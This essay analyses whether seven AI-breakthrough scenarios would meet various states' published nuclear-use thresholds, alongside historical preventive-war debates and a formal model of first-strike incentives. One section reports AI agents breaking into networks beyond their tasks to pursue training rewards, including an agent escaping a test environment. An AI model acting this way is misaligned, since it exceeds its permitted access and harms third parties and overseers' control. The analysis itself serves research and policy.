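Suspicion makes false alarms more likely. Stefanovich (2025) observes in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* that a state may see almost any disruptive military technology its potential adversary develops as an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage. Commercial AI models can also help analyse satellite images, so A's officials could find something alarming in many new products. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects outsiders to find it hard to track AI progress precisely, and argues that leaders' beliefs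 about that progress matter more for stability than its actual pace.

B may also try to shape A's beliefs about B's capability. If A is convinced that B can disarm it, B gains bargaining power whether or not the system works. Careless boasting can have a similar effect, which is one reason Lalwani wants governments to be careful with statements about racing to build an AI wonder weapon.

A would find it hard to expose a bluff, because B has a good excuse for offering no proof. If B showed A where A's launchers were, A would move them and look for the weakness that had given them away. A country with a real capability therefore has a strong reason to keep it secret, so A should give little weight to a boast without evidence but can't take much comfort from silence either. It has to rely mainly on things that B would struggle to hide, such as new satellites, large exercises and changes in the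 readiness of B's forces.

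## Testing AI scenarios against the wording

A doctrine may clearly exclude one form of breakthrough by B but not another. The seven scenarios below range from B training a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, to B visibly preparing a disarming strike. In each, A knows the facts and B's capability works, however doubtful that would be in practice, so the only question is whether A's published wording covers the case.

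A scenario "fits" if the wording names that kind of event or plainly describes it. It is "arguable" if A's government could claim that the scenario meets the threshold without contradicting anything it has published. It "does not fit" if the government would have to ignore one of its own conditions. An arguable case does not meet a declared threshold, because A has never told B that it would count.

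In the table, "No" means "does not fit".

| Scenario | Stage reached | Russia | United States | Britain | France | North Korea | Pakistan, India, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent system trained | Laboratory result | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Expected disarming option | Military option, then deployed | No | Arguable once deployed | No | No | Arguable once deployed | No |
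| Expected decapitation option | Military option, then deployed | No | Arguable once deployed | No | No | No | No |
| Near-leakproof missile defence | Deployed | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden access to nuclear command networks | Deployed, possibly more | Arguable | Arguable | No | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Ultimatum backed by a capability | Deployed, with a threat | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No |
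| Disarming strike in preparation | Preparations | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Fits | No |

The last column covers three states, so there are 56 verdicts. Of these, 41 are "does not fit" and only one is "fits".

None of the scenarios meets India's or China's declared threshold, because both countries have promised to wait for an attack with particular weapons. The verdicts for Pakistan are less certain, because General Kidwai's four thresholds may not be its whole policy, but each threshold requires an Indian action with large, visible results. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) mentions an Indian attack on nuclear-related infrastructure during the 2025 war between India and Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is consistent with a threshold that requires the loss of a large part of its forces.

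### A superintelligent system in a data centre

Suppose B has finished training the system but has not yet used it to design a weapon, and B's armed forces have no access to it. The American "extreme circumstances" clause and North Korea's "catastrophic crisis" clause come closest to covering this case, because neither mentions an attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by Hendrycks and Khoja in AI Frontiers, makes the best argument that the scenario fits. It argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, and it expects powerful nations to see such a rival as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". If that is right, A faces about as extreme a circumstance as a country can.

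The scenario does not fit any state's wording. North Korea's law requires an attack to be imminent, but "imminent" in the scenario describes how dangerous B looks. The crisis clause does not apply either, because North Korea still has other choices at this stage, such as sabotaging the project. The American sentence is about defending vital interests, and B has not yet endangered any.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that either might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The crisis also shows that a government can respond to a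 capability without making it a nuclear threshold. In October 1962 President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but he threatened full retaliation only if it launched one.

### Options to disarm or decapitate

In the next scenario, B's planners have connected the system to accurate missiles and undersea drones, and A expects the plan to work. B's military option exists only on paper at first, and becomes a deployed one once the weapons are in the field and the crews have trained.

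If a rival deployed a capability that could take away the United States' ability to retaliate, this would arguably meet the American threshold. Washington has said that attacks on its nuclear forces could be extreme circumstances, and its list of examples is not exhaustive. A President could claim that losing the ability to retaliate would be as serious as any of the listed attacks, and that the country has to act while it still can. The main argument against this is that all the examples are attacks, and that in 2018 the Pentagon treated a breakthrough of this kind as a reason to change American forces and policy.

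In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach to vulnerable forces. They sought to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by giving priority to "highly survivable systems" (cited in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Both governments treated vulnerability as a problem that each should solve by changing what it built.

Once B has deployed the option, North Korea could also make an arguable case by claiming a catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state. The weak point would be its law's main principle, which reserves nuclear weapons for responding to outside aggression. The scenario does not fit Russia's conditions, because they all require somebody to have acted and B has not. It does not fit the British or French wording either, because both require self-defence, which a deployed weapon alone does not justify.

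A decapitation option might depend on tracking people rather than missiles. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, includes "leadership groups" among the mobile targets that AI can help an attacker track and destroy. He compares this to American car insurers, whose phone apps record where customers go and how sharply they accelerate, and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. B might similarly learn the movements of A's president from the phones of drivers and bodyguards.

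The best argument for treating this as meeting a threshold is that A may have no one left to order a response after the attack. Russia and the United States both fear interference with nuclear command enough to name it in their published wording. But following a president's car does not interfere with nuclear command, and A has other remedies, such as moving its leaders unpredictably, naming more successors or arranging for surviving forces to retaliate. The case under the American wording is therefore arguable, but weaker than it is for a disarming option.

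A rival's AI breakthrough alone does not fit North Korea's wording, although the country's leaders fear decapitation more than most. South Korea already has an open plan to target them, and the North has responded with a law that provides for automatic retaliation. Having that option would make it hard for Pyongyang to claim that it had no choice but to strike first.

### A near-leakproof missile defence

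In this scenario, B fields interceptors that could stop almost every missile A launches. The closest wording anywhere is in Russia's *Fundamentals*, which mention missile defence twice, including systems in space.

It appears in paragraph 15, which lists dangers and does not authorise nuclear use. Russian specialists read it the same way. In comments that the Russian International Affairs Council collected after the 2024 text appeared, Pyotr Topychkanov of the research institute IMEMO wrote that the listed dangers are not in themselves a reason to use nuclear weapons. Oleg Krivolapov thought the detail should make clear to adversaries that Moscow would use nuclear weapons only in response to the specified forms of aggression. Prokhor Tebin was more cautious and said that the document keeps significant ambiguity. Some of its terms, such as "massive" and "critical", are certainly vague, but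 this does not make a listed danger a condition for nuclear use.

A perfect shield might remove A's deterrent about as completely as a disarming strike would, but it destroys nothing that belongs to A, and B would need other weapons to attack. B's interceptors are far better than any that exist today, but paragraph 15 sets no level of performance at which a danger moves into another category.

The scenario comes closest to the phrase about vital interests in the US wording and the crisis clause in North Korea's. It meets neither, because a shield is not a threat until B combines it with a means of attack. Once B does that, A faces a disarming option, and the verdicts for that scenario apply.

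### Hidden access to the command network

Suppose A's technicians find foreign code in a network that carries launch orders and trace it to B with reasonable confidence. The code has been there for eight months without damaging anything or delaying an order. B could perhaps use this access to stop A from retaliating. That makes the access a deployed option, but one could also say that B has already carried out the first part of an attack.

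The closest clause is Russia's condition 19(c), which covers an adversary's *vozdeystviye* (effect) on facilities that Russia needs to retaliate. One English translation renders the word as "affecting" and another as "a strike". Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* uses "damage" in its summary of the condition. Dormant code might be an action that affects the network, but it is neither a strike nor damage.

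The best argument that it does starts with the fact that the machines will now take instructions from B as well as A, so A can no longer be sure that an order will get through. A may also have to take part of the network out of service to clean it. Stefanovich (2020), in *Russia's Basic Principles and the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, interprets 19(c) as covering "any interference of any kind" that would undermine nuclear retaliation, and reports a wide consensus among Russian experts that this includes cyber threats. He was writing about the 2020 doctrine, but the Jamestown Foundation notes that Russia carried the condition over into the 2024 text.

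But an undetected tap leaves the network working exactly as it did before. If that counts as an effect, ordinary espionage meets the threshold, just as ordinary reconnaissance would if locating a launcher counted. Even Stefanovich's broad interpretation requires interference that would undermine retaliation, which merely copying messages would not do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Retaliation* describes the Russian policy more narrowly still, as covering massive cyber action "if the intent is to disable" command and control, though 19(c) does not mention intent.

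One could therefore argue that dormant access meets Russia's declared threshold, and the argument is much stronger if the code could block orders than if it could only read them.

The American examples of 2018 also cover nuclear command and warning systems, and Stefanovich sees a relative symmetry between the Russian and American declarations. They are alike in what they protect, but the American examples require a significant attack, while the Russian condition requires only an effect. In ordinary English, code that has done nothing is not an attack. A President who wanted to cite such code as grounds for nuclear use would have to rely on the list of examples being open and on the broader phrase "extreme circumstances", so the case is arguable under the American wording but weaker than under the Russian.

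The verdict changes with what the technicians find.

| What A finds | Russia's 19(c) | American wording |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a supplier's office network, with no route to launch orders | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Code that copies messages on the launch network | Arguable, but weak | Does not fit |
| Dormant code that could block launch orders | Arguable | Arguable |
| Code that has blocked orders or falsified warning data | Fits | Fits if the disruption was significant |

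Falsified data may become more of a problem than blocked orders. Arms Control Today reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems, partly to process information faster. B could tamper with what A's leaders see, for instance by making an AI tool overlook incoming missiles, without blocking any launch orders. That would affect the infrastructure under 19(c), and it would probably be an attack on "warning and attack assessment capabilities" in the American sense, even if every system kept running.

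Among the other states, North Korea's wording comes closest to fitting. Its law covers a non-nuclear attack on the nuclear command organisation, including one it judges to be near, and a nervous government could easily take the code as a sign of such an attack. The case for France is only just arguable. Its wording refers to aggression of any form against its vital interests, but France would also have to show extreme circumstances of self-defence. Britain's wording does not fit unless something else shows that an attack is coming. Stefanovich found in 2020 that British officials acknowledged the cyber threat to nuclear systems, but he saw no sign that they counted it among the extreme threats that nuclear weapons deter.

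Finding the code also weakens A's case, because A can then remove it, disconnect the affected machines and send orders by another route. B's option is therefore worth much less once A knows about it. A will worry more about code it has not found. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an adversary had already compromised its systems. That gives A good reason to search the rest of its networks, but A cannot base a claim under 19(c) on code it only suspects is there.

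### Spying or preparing to attack

If B admits anything, it will probably say it was only spying. Stefanovich points out that nearly identical tools can collect information from a system or attack it, and that it is hard to establish who was responsible. A tool built for spying can usually download a destructive component later, so even if A finds nothing destructive in the code today, it cannot rule out an attack.

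Some findings would still tell A a good deal:

- **Which machines B chose.** Messages between commanders are worth reading. A power controller at a missile base holds few secrets, so code found there is more likely to be for sabotage.
- **How many routes B covered.** A spy needs only one copy of a message, whereas an attacker has to block every route by which an order could travel. The same code on the main network and all its backups is a bad sign.
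- **What the code has been doing.** If it has sent nothing home in eight months, it is not much use for spying.
- **What would activate it.** Code that waits for a launch order before it acts is almost certainly there to stop one.

Even a strong clue may leave spying the more likely explanation. Suppose A starts by putting the chance that B planted the code for an attack at 10 per cent. It then finds the code on every backup, which it would expect in 60 per cent of attack operations and 10 per cent of spying operations. The chance that B planted it for an attack becomes:

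(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40 per cent

This is the chance that B wants to be able to disable the network. B could want that ability without being about to use it, since armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments never decide to fight. To show that an attack was near, A would need evidence from outside the network, such as B raising the readiness of its missiles.

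Stefanovich suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty try to identify the crucial parts of their nuclear systems where any interference might bring nuclear retaliation. He also proposes that they discuss how to attribute attacks and take cyber weapons apart. An agreed list would make B's choice of machines much better evidence, because B could no longer claim not to have known what the network was for. But the list would also show B what to target, so governments may prefer to keep it secret.

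### An intrusion that no government ordered

A might correctly trace the code to a computer in B and still be wrong to blame B's government, because an AI agent might break into a system nobody told it to attack. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR each reported on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, and a UK AI Security Institute report on a security incident, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break their constraints to earn the rewards they are trained to pursue.

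Suppose a private laboratory in B gives such an agent a hacking exercise and mistakenly leaves it connected to the internet. The agent could get into a real network in A while trying to complete the exercise, and the intrusion would not be evidence of what B's government intends.

Militaries normally keep nuclear networks off the internet, so an AI agent that accidentally left its test environment would be much more likely to reach a supplier's system than a launch network. If A finds foreign code on an isolated launch network, a deliberate operation is still the best explanation, but an accident is quite plausible if the code is at a company that makes parts for the network. A model might have copied the same files from that company that a spy would want.

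Condition 19(c) requires the action to be an "adversary's". The text does not define the word, but a private company's botched test would hardly qualify, even if the company is in a hostile country. In the American case, an accident could still do real harm, but a President would find it harder to present a nuclear strike on B as defence if B's government had attacked nobody.

B could call a deliberate intrusion an accident, so A could reasonably ask for the company's test records. A should trust the explanation more if B gave it before A complained. But B's government might not have an explanation ready if a private laboratory ran the test, because officials may be learning about the intrusion from A.

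### An ultimatum

In this scenario, B has deployed a disarming option and tells A to withdraw its forces from a disputed island within 48 hours or lose its nuclear weapons. Unlike in most of the other scenarios, B has stated what it intends to do and when. The best argument that this meets an American, British or French threshold is that B has set a time for an attack and A would be defending itself against it. North Korea could make the same argument, or claim that it faces a catastrophic crisis that leaves it no other choice.

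The argument against counting this scenario is that B has not decided to attack. It has threatened to attack if A refuses, and A can avoid this by giving in, or gain time by negotiating. A may also doubt that B means it. For these four states the scenario is arguable, and the case for counting it gets stronger as the deadline approaches and B's forces begin to move. It would not fit Britain's or France's wording if B demanded lower tariffs without mentioning its new capability, because A would then be resisting pressure, not an attack.

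Even with the deadline, the scenario does not meet Russia's wording. The ultimatum may well create a "critical threat" to Russian sovereignty, but 19(d) requires the threat to come from aggression with conventional weapons, and B has only threatened to use them.

Goldstein and Salib describe a harsher version in Lawfare, in which one nuclear power's AI disables another's arsenal and the first power can then threaten a nuclear strike without fear of reprisal. Disabling Russia's arsenal would almost certainly meet 19(c), and disabling America's would be a significant attack on its nuclear forces. India's and China's promises would still forbid nuclear use if the attacker had used no nuclear weapon (or, in India's case, no nuclear, biological or chemical weapon). The difference might have little practical effect, because a state can't use an arsenal that has been entirely disabled.

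### A disarming strike in preparation

Finally, A sees B making what look like preparations for an attack. B's undersea drones move towards A's patrol areas, its missile crews cancel leave and its leaders go to shelters. North Korea's wording fits this case, because its law allows nuclear use when it judges that an attack on its leadership, command or important strategic targets is near. The drones might be on an exercise, but the law requires only a judgement, and a government would base that judgement on signs like these.

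Of the arguable cases, the United States' is the strongest. An impending strike on its nuclear forces would plainly endanger its vital interests, although all the examples it has published are attacks. For Britain and France, the answer depends on how early self-defence can begin.

Russia's *Fundamentals* mention several things that B might do while preparing, such as holding large military exercises near Russia's borders and building up forces next to its territory. But both are in paragraph 15, which lists dangers, not conditions for nuclear use.

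Russia's listed conditions do not include this one, but Russia has not promised to wait for its own destruction, and a Russian official might say that no government would publish such a promise. B would also probably want to jam or break into Russia's command network shortly before the strike. If Russia detected that, 19(c) would apply while B's missiles were still on the ground.

B's capability also affects how A interprets these signs. Rendall and colleagues think that fear of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. Before the breakthrough, A might have taken cancelled leave and a few drones for an exercise. Afterwards the same signs could look like the start of a strike, and under North Korea's wording that impression may be enough to meet the threshold.

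### Where writers on AI disagree

Few writers on superintelligence test it against the text of nuclear doctrines. Stefanovich comes close in his work on cyberattacks, and under his broad interpretation of 19(c), the verdict for Russia on dormant access would be closer to "fits". Most of the others argue from what a threatened state would have to do to survive, and several would consider some of the 41 "does not fit" verdicts irrelevant.

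Katzke and Futerman go furthest in considering nuclear use. They argue that if superintelligence could plausibly break deterrence, nuclear-armed rivals would rationally see an American project as an existential threat, which might warrant a "preemptive" attack on data centres and chip factories. The attacker might use cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. But they say the attack would have to come before B had developed the system. B could not yet be about to attack with it, so the strike would be preventive in the usual military sense. Someone who took "preemptive" at face value could easily conclude that an imminent-attack clause applied.

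*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the word in the same way. It predicts that a state falling behind will probably attack the leader's AI programme once it is obvious that waiting will worsen its position, and calls this a "preemptive attack". That is almost the textbook motive for preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that great powers should rely on restraint and assurance rather than "threats of preventive war", which is the more accurate term.

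This choice of word often rests on the assumption that B will use whatever it can. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the assumption by arguing that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, whatever it promises. Patell and Guest reject it, since having a decisive advantage is different from wanting to use it, but they also explain why the assumption is tempting. A government's aims can change when new leaders arrive, or when domination becomes possible for the first time, so even sincere promises from B today may be a poor guide to its behaviour in five years. This is a sound reason for A to protect its forces early, but it does not meet the requirement in most of the clauses that an attack take place.

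Other writers treat B's expected dominance as if it were already aggression. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the threat of mutual destruction no longer deters states in a race for AGI, because they see losing sovereignty as worse. Russia's 19(d) also refers to sovereignty, but it concerns aggression that has begun, while the Lowy argument concerns what B may be able to do to A after winning the race. A forecast that B will dominate A could therefore be correct without describing any act that meets the condition.

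The forecasts differ most from declared policy in China's case. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge China's no-first-use policy but say its nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on it. A larger arsenal may be a reason to doubt that China would keep its pledge, but it does not change what the pledge says. Delaney lists nuclear strikes among the possible Chinese responses to an American superintelligence project without discussing the pledge. His estimates imply a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China would expect such a project to disempower it and would set American AI back by at least six months. He expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, neither of which would break its nuclear pledge.

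Forecasters also disagree about how likely a preventive war is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether AGI could give states an incentive to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Patell and Guest place this paper at the low end of the range of estimates and the work of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. None of these arguments requires a declared nuclear threshold, because a state can start a preventive war with conventional weapons, and most nuclear doctrines set no conditions for that.

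## Whether states would keep to their wording

If B's breakthrough meets none of A's published conditions, A's doctrine does not provide for a nuclear response. A's leaders could order one anyway. How likely they are to do so depends on how much the doctrine constrains them.

One view is that a state's declared wording constrains its leaders a good deal, mostly before a crisis begins. Armed forces prepare and practise the options that their guidance calls for, and a leader can't easily improvise others. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which suited a policy of retaliation and would have made a sudden first strike hard to organise. Its new silos may be changing that. Breaking one nuclear promise also makes a state's other promises less believable, and allies can object. After President Truman told reporters in November 1950 that the use of the atomic bomb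 in Korea had always been under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within a week to seek reassurance.

The opposing view is that a leader who expects to lose the deterrent will reinterpret the text or ignore it. In several nuclear-armed states, the person who decides on nuclear use can also approve a new doctrine. A government that expects to be defenceless against B next year has little reason to protect its reputation. Reinterpreting the text may also be easier than openly defying it, since Medvedev has already claimed that a doctrine permits a preventive strike when it does not mention one.

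A leader could also keep to a doctrine's wording while trying to bring about the condition it sets. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would look like the aggressor. If A's doctrine allowed nuclear use only after an attack, A might similarly provoke B, or wait for an incident that it could call an attack.

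No government has used nuclear weapons because a rival became more capable, but several have discussed using force for that reason.

### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

The United States had the only atomic bombs until August 1949. Early in 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. Washington did not adopt this proposal for preventive war.

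The debate became more serious after the first Soviet test. NSC 68, a policy paper written for Truman in April 1950, estimated that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. It considered striking first but judged that an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also rejected the idea on moral grounds, and expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant.

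Some officials disagreed in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

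President Eisenhower returned to the question of preventive war after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. He wondered in a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, whether an endless arms race might oblige the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". By the following summer he had turned firmly against the idea. He asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left a ruined continent without a government, and told the press that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. The national security policy he approved in January 1955 rejected both preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war".

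The last phrase shows that officials had thought of the manoeuvre Fischer describes. But the written ban came at the end of the debate and recorded a decision Eisenhower had already made for other reasons, so it is better evidence that leaders dislike preventive nuclear war than that a written ban can stop one.

### China's bomb, 1963 to 1969

When American intelligence saw that China was close to a nuclear test, the Kennedy administration looked for ways to prevent it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from sabotage and blockade to conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

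In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites because he thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks. The United States also might not know where all the facilities were, and China could rebuild the ones it lost. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack, preferring to let the test take place. If the two countries started fighting for some other reason, they said, Washington should seriously consider attacking the nuclear sites. China tested its bomb a month later.

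The advisers held that the capability alone was not enough, but that it might become a target if fighting had already begun. This is roughly the rule that most nuclear doctrines now contain, though no published text required the advisers to follow it.

Five years later the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack the same programme. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the Ussuri river in March 1969, and clashes continued into the summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked the American diplomat William Stearman over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist who often carried messages for the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike on China's test site.

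Moscow may have been bluffing. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October, so the hints may have achieved what the Soviet leaders wanted. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister had favoured a massive nuclear attack and that others had resisted. His memoir is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, but if he was right, at least one senior leader wanted to go much further than Moscow did.

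The case also only partly resembles B's breakthrough, because the two armies had already exchanged fire. Moscow could have described a strike as part of a conflict that China had started.

### Missile defence, 1983 and 2012

In the earlier cases the rival was gaining a deterrent, but President Reagan's proposal on 23 March 1983 for a shield against ballistic missiles gave the Soviet Union reason to fear losing its own. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told *Pravda* that the plan was a bid to disarm the Soviet Union in the face of the American nuclear threat.

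This case tests a published commitment more directly, because the Soviet Union had promised less than a year before not to use nuclear weapons first. It kept that promise. In August Andropov offered a moratorium on putting anti-satellite weapons in space, and a group of scientists under Yevgeny Velikhov argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield for much less than it would cost to build. Papers saved by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, show that the larger response that followed included research into Soviet missile defences and ways to get missiles past American ones.

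The Soviet no-first-use pledge may have had little to do with Moscow's restraint. Reagan had announced a research programme, and a working missile shield was many years away at best. Moscow had time, and it had less destructive ways to respond than nuclear war. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993 because its conventional forces had become weak, and it did so simply by publishing a new doctrine.

From 1981, fear of a disarming attack led the KGB to run an operation known as RYAN, in which officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike, such as lights burning late in government ministries. The operation shows how a government that thinks itself vulnerable can start to see ordinary activity as a warning, although missile defence did not cause it, since it began before Reagan's speech.

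Russia made a more explicit threat on 3 May 2012. General Nikolai Makarov, chief of the Russian General Staff, told a conference in Moscow, with NATO officials in the audience, that Russia would decide on the pre-emptive use of available strike weapons against missile defence sites in Europe if the situation worsened. He argued that a shield could give its owner the illusion that it could launch a disarming strike without punishment, which is close to the argument A might make about B.

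Makarov did not say that the weapons would be nuclear. He mentioned Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The doctrine in force at the time listed missile defence as a danger but did not authorise attacks on it. The American site in Romania began operating in 2016, and the one in Poland joined NATO's missile defence in 2024. Russia moved the Iskanders to Kaliningrad and developed weapons meant to evade the defences, but it attacked neither site.

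These episodes are evidence against the view that a frightened government will soon abandon its own wording. They are weaker evidence that the wording restrains it, because the surviving documents mostly record other reasons for restraint: the strike might fail, the enemy could hit back, the rival's gain was tolerable, or there was still time. Some of those reasons would disappear in A's worst case. None of these governments had good evidence that its deterrent was about to stop working.

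### Why a declining state may want to fight early

Military Strategy Magazine traces the impulse to attack a rising rival at least to the Peloponnesian War. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, points out that a balance of power usually protects peace because outsiders join the side that is likely to lose. But by the same reasoning, preventive war can make sense when one state is growing too strong for the others to balance later.

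In 1995 James Fearon described the underlying difficulty as a commitment problem. Suppose A and B are quarrelling over something worth 100 to each. If they fight today, A has an even chance of winning and loses 20 in the fighting either way, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to A. After B's breakthrough, A would almost certainly lose a war, so B could take everything without one. B can promise today to leave A with 40, but nothing would make B keep that promise after the breakthrough. A may therefore choose war now, although both sides would do better with a deal that lasted.

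Nuclear weapons change this calculation by making war more destructive. If A would lose 500 by going to war, fighting is worth 50 − 500 = −450, and A does better to concede everything in dispute. This holds for an island or a trade dispute, but not if A becomes convinced that B will destroy A anyway, because then giving in saves nothing.

How long the shift lasts also matters. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived. If A could steal B's model within a few months, it would have a good reason to wait out its weakness.

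### A threshold for striking first

The economist David Tan has put the nuclear side of this choice into a formula. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that concerns the race to AGI, uses nuclear deterrence for comparison. A state is considering a first strike. The strike succeeds with probability π, which means that it destroys the rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate. V is the value of the prize if it succeeds, D is the cost of the catastrophe if it fails, and I is the cost of acting at all, which the state pays either way. Waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

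πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

Solving for V gives the smallest prize that would make a strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I = 10 and D = 1,000, in any unit, and the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success (π = 0.9), V* is (10 + 100) / 0.9, or about 122. If π falls to 0.5, V* rises to (10 + 500) / 0.5, or 1,020. The prize must then be more than eight times as large as before, and larger than the catastrophe the state is risking.

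Tan also derives a threshold for deploying AGI before a rival does. It is I / ((1 − 2S)π), where S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second and π is the chance that the AGI turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. D, the cost of a disaster if the AGI is misaligned, no longer appears because a misaligned AGI would ruin both countries whichever of them deployed it. A country that expects its rival to deploy anyway can't avoid the disaster by waiting.

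| π | Nuclear first strike, V* | AGI race with S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 | 10.1 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 100 |

The paper's best-known phrase, the "suicide region", refers to the gap between two thresholds. With these numbers and π at 0.9, a country would deploy AGI once the prize exceeded 11, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 122. Between those values, the country would race even though it expected a net loss from doing so. A worse disaster would widen the gap without slowing the race.

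For B's breakthrough, the nuclear column matters more, and it matters first for B. An AI that finds A's launchers raises B's chance of a successful first strike without improving A's chance of disarming B. If π rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the prize B needs falls from 1,020 to 122.

A's position differs from the formula in another way, because A does not expect waiting to preserve the status quo. Let W be the loss that A expects if it waits. Even with no prize to win, a strike is then worthwhile if

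W > I + (1 − π)D

If A has a 90 per cent chance of disarming B (π = 0.9), it would strike to avoid an expected loss of more than 110. At π = 0.5 the threshold rises to 510, equivalent to a 51 per cent chance of suffering the full catastrophe. At π = 0.1 it is 910, so A's government would have to be almost certain that B was going to attack. This is a strong argument that a weak state gains nothing by striking, provided that its leaders estimate π honestly and don't prefer a desperate gamble to a slow defeat.

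The model also assumes that governments are indifferent to risk, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 10. Most leaders would probably require a larger gain before risking their country. The model allows only two outcomes for a strike, but a partly successful one might leave A facing ten warheads instead of two hundred.

### Whether the AI race has a retaliatory brake

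Tan asserts that the AGI race has no credible second strike, because a country with an aligned AGI would dominate its rival in every domain and leave it nothing to retaliate with. The second mover's share, S, would therefore be close to zero.

That assumption is doubtful when the second mover has nuclear weapons. Deploying an AGI does not in itself destroy submarines, so B would still have to carry out a disarming strike before it could dictate to A, and until then it has to allow for A's response. Setting S at zero in the model amounts to assuming that AI defeats the second strike, which specialists dispute.

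In the equations, the threshold for deploying first depends heavily on what the loser keeps. With π at 0.9, the threshold is about 11 if the loser gets nothing, and about 56 if A's surviving arsenal lets it keep 40 per cent of what is at stake. If A keeps half, the threshold becomes infinite, because coming first no longer brings any advantage over coming second. An arsenal can protect A's independence, though it does not give A half of B's economic gains. In the model, second place is so frightening because A would lose that independence.

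A's threat of nuclear retaliation can deter B from attacking or making extreme demands. It is much less likely to deter B from training a model, because few people would believe A would start a nuclear war over a training run. It also offers no protection against an AGI that escapes B's control and harms both countries. Tan's warning about reckless deployment could therefore be right even if the claim about nuclear weapons is wrong.

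Better information might not calm A either. Tan expects reliable monitoring to slow the race while both countries are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time. Once one is close, the other can see that too and may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a treaty that shares the prize. In the example above, the second country would need about 48 per cent of the prize to raise the threshold to the level that is best for both countries together. Few governments would find it easy to promise that much, and a promise to share later suffers from the same commitment problem that makes early war attractive.

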